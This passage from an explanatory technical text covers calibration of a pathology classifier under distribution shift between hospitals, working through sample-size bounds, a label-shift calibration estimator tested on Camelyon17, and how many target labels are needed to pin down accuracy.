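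Importance weighting needs target patches to estimate how common each kind of patch is in the target. If a rare tissue type makes up 1% of the target, a random sample of 100 patches has a 37% chance of containing none of it. A sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate its frequency to within about 10% of the true value. Collecting more target patches does not fix the shortage of labelled source patches that resemble the target.

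### Filling the confidence bins

ECL, the training loss of Dong and colleagues, needs more data because it compares source and target separately in every confidence bin. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated loss differs from its true value by at most a constant times

√( log(2BK/δ) × Σ_j w_j (1/n_tj + 1/n_sj) )

where B is the number of bins, K is the number of classes, and n_tj and n_sj are the numbers of target and source images in bin j. The weight w_j is the share of target images in that bin, or n_tj/n_t.

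Multiplying w_j by 1/n_tj gives 1/n_t for every bin, so the target part of the sum is B/n_t. An error of at most ε therefore takes a number of target images of the order of B/ε². For 15 bins and an error of 2 points, this is

15 / 0.02² = 37,500

before the constant and the logarithm. With two classes and δ = 5%, the logarithm alone multiplies it by about 7.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer images may be enough in practice. If the estimated chances of a correct prediction vary within each bin with a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 images per bin are enough to estimate the bin's average to within about 1 point. Fifteen equally full bins would therefore need 1,500 target images.

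The largest errors come from bins that are common in the target but rare in the source. Bins with few target images contribute less because their weight w_j is small. If each hospital has 10,000 images, and one bin contains 30% of the target images but only ten source images, that bin adds 0.3/10 = 0.03 to the sum. This is 20 times the entire target part, which is 15/10,000 = 0.0015. With a million target images, the target part would nearly vanish, but the 0.03 would remain.

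Bins with many target images but few source images are likely after a large shift. If a network was at least 95% confident on almost every source image, few source images have a confidence of 60% or 70%, but many target images may. The hospital then needs more source images at those confidence levels, not more target images.

The theorem covers only the sampling error in the loss. It assumes that the network's estimates of its own correctness are accurate, and adding unlabelled images cannot make them accurate.

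### Measuring calibration error without labels

A hospital may want to know its calibration error before trying to reduce it. This is possible without target labels if the only change is in how common each class is. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, estimate how often class y occurs among target images in a given bin by

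w_y × s_y / t

where w_y is the target frequency of class y divided by its source frequency. The share of all source images that belong to class y and fall into the bin is s_y, and t is the share of all target images that fall into it.

In the earlier example of a rare disease, the network was right on 90% of the patches in each class, and the share of tumour patches was 50% at the source and 5% at the target. The "tumour" predictions contain 14% of all target patches, and the tumours among them make up 45% of all source patches. With a class weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, the estimate is

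0.1 × 0.45 / 0.14 = 0.32

so only 32% of the "tumour" predictions are right, which agrees with the earlier result.

The hospital can also infer the 5% from unlabelled patches. If π is the share of tumour patches, the network labels a fraction 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of all patches "tumour". Setting this equal to the observed 14% gives π = 5%. With 1,000 target patches, the standard error of this estimate is 1.4 percentage points, which is large compared with 5%. With 10,000, it is 0.4 points.

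Popordanoska and colleagues tested their estimator on Camelyon17, comparing it with the error computed from target labels:

- **Number of images.** They used equally many source and target patches, from 1,000 to 10,000 of each. The estimate was furthest from the true value with 1,000. Both numbers rose together, so this test can't show whether the labelled or the unlabelled patches helped.
- **Ratio of source to target.** The estimate stayed reliable even with five times as many target patches as source patches.
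- **Size of the shift.** The source had five healthy patches for every tumour patch. The estimate followed the true error even when the target had four tumour patches for every healthy one, but its variance grew.
- **Number of bins.** Estimates with 10, 15 and 20 bins were close to the true value, while 50 bins gave a larger discrepancy.

Scarce source labels were a greater problem. The estimate became less accurate as tumours became rarer in the source data, down to 160 tumour patches among 16,000 healthy ones. In a test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the class weights became unreliable when a class had fewer than 20 source images.

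Popordanoska and colleagues also derive the variance of the estimate, which a hospital could use to judge whether it has enough data. But the variance is informative only if the shift is label shift. In the Camelyon17 tests, they formed the target from part of the original training set and changed only the class ratio, so the results do not cover a new hospital that stains its slides differently. They leave covariate shift to future work.

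A new stain can bias the estimate. Suppose half of the patches at each hospital contain tumour, but the new stain makes the network label 70% of patches "tumour". The same equation then gives a prevalence of 75%. More unlabelled patches would only narrow the margin of error around this wrong figure.

### What no amount of unlabelled data reveals

The same problem affects every method in some form. Two versions of the second hospital could produce exactly the same patches, yet the network's same predictions could be right 95% of the time in one and only 80% of the time in the other, because the pathologists there define "tumour" differently.

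Any method that uses source data and unlabelled target images has the same inputs in both hospitals, so it must return the same confidence. ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. A mean confidence of 87.5% therefore gives an ECE of at least 7.5 points in both hospitals, and any other mean confidence gives a higher minimum in one of them. In general, if the images are consistent with two different accuracies, a recalibration method can't guarantee an ECE below half the difference between them, even with infinitely many images.

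Methods avoid this limit by making assumptions that rule out one of the two hospitals. Dong and colleagues assume that p(y | x) has not changed, which excludes a new definition of "tumour". Popordanoska and colleagues assume that only the class frequencies have changed. Hu and colleagues assume that mistakes lie near the boundaries between classes. They do not rely on covariate shift, and they present PseudoCal as suitable for label shift too. PseudoCal would create the same blends and pseudo-labels in both imaginary hospitals, so it would produce the same temperature for both.

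Unlabelled images can provide evidence against some of these assumptions. For example, if the features of the target images lie far from all source features, a change in class frequencies alone cannot explain the difference. But no test on unlabelled images can confirm that p(y | x) is the same in the source and target data.

### What a few labels add

A small number of target labels can distinguish between two possible accuracies when unlabelled images cannot. If a pathologist labels 50 randomly chosen patches, the network should get about 2.5 of them wrong on average if its accuracy is 95%, and about 10 if it is 80%. A hospital that assumed 80% after six or more mistakes, and 95% otherwise, would be wrong less than 5% of the time whichever accuracy was correct.

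The hospital can measure mean confidence on thousands of unlabelled patches and accuracy on the labelled ones, then choose the temperature that makes the two equal. If the network is right 80% of the time, an accuracy estimate from about 40 to 110 randomly chosen labels is off by 3 to 5 points on average, the same as the label-free estimates of Penso and Goldberger. With 400 labels, the standard error is 2 points. Unlike the label-free estimates, an estimate from labels requires no assumption about how the source and target are related.

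Matching the overall averages still misses errors that cancel, as in the example of clear and difficult patches. To find these errors, the hospital has to label patches from each confidence group. With 200 labels per group, the standard error of each group's accuracy would be about 2 points, which is usually small enough to detect 5-point gaps like those in the example.
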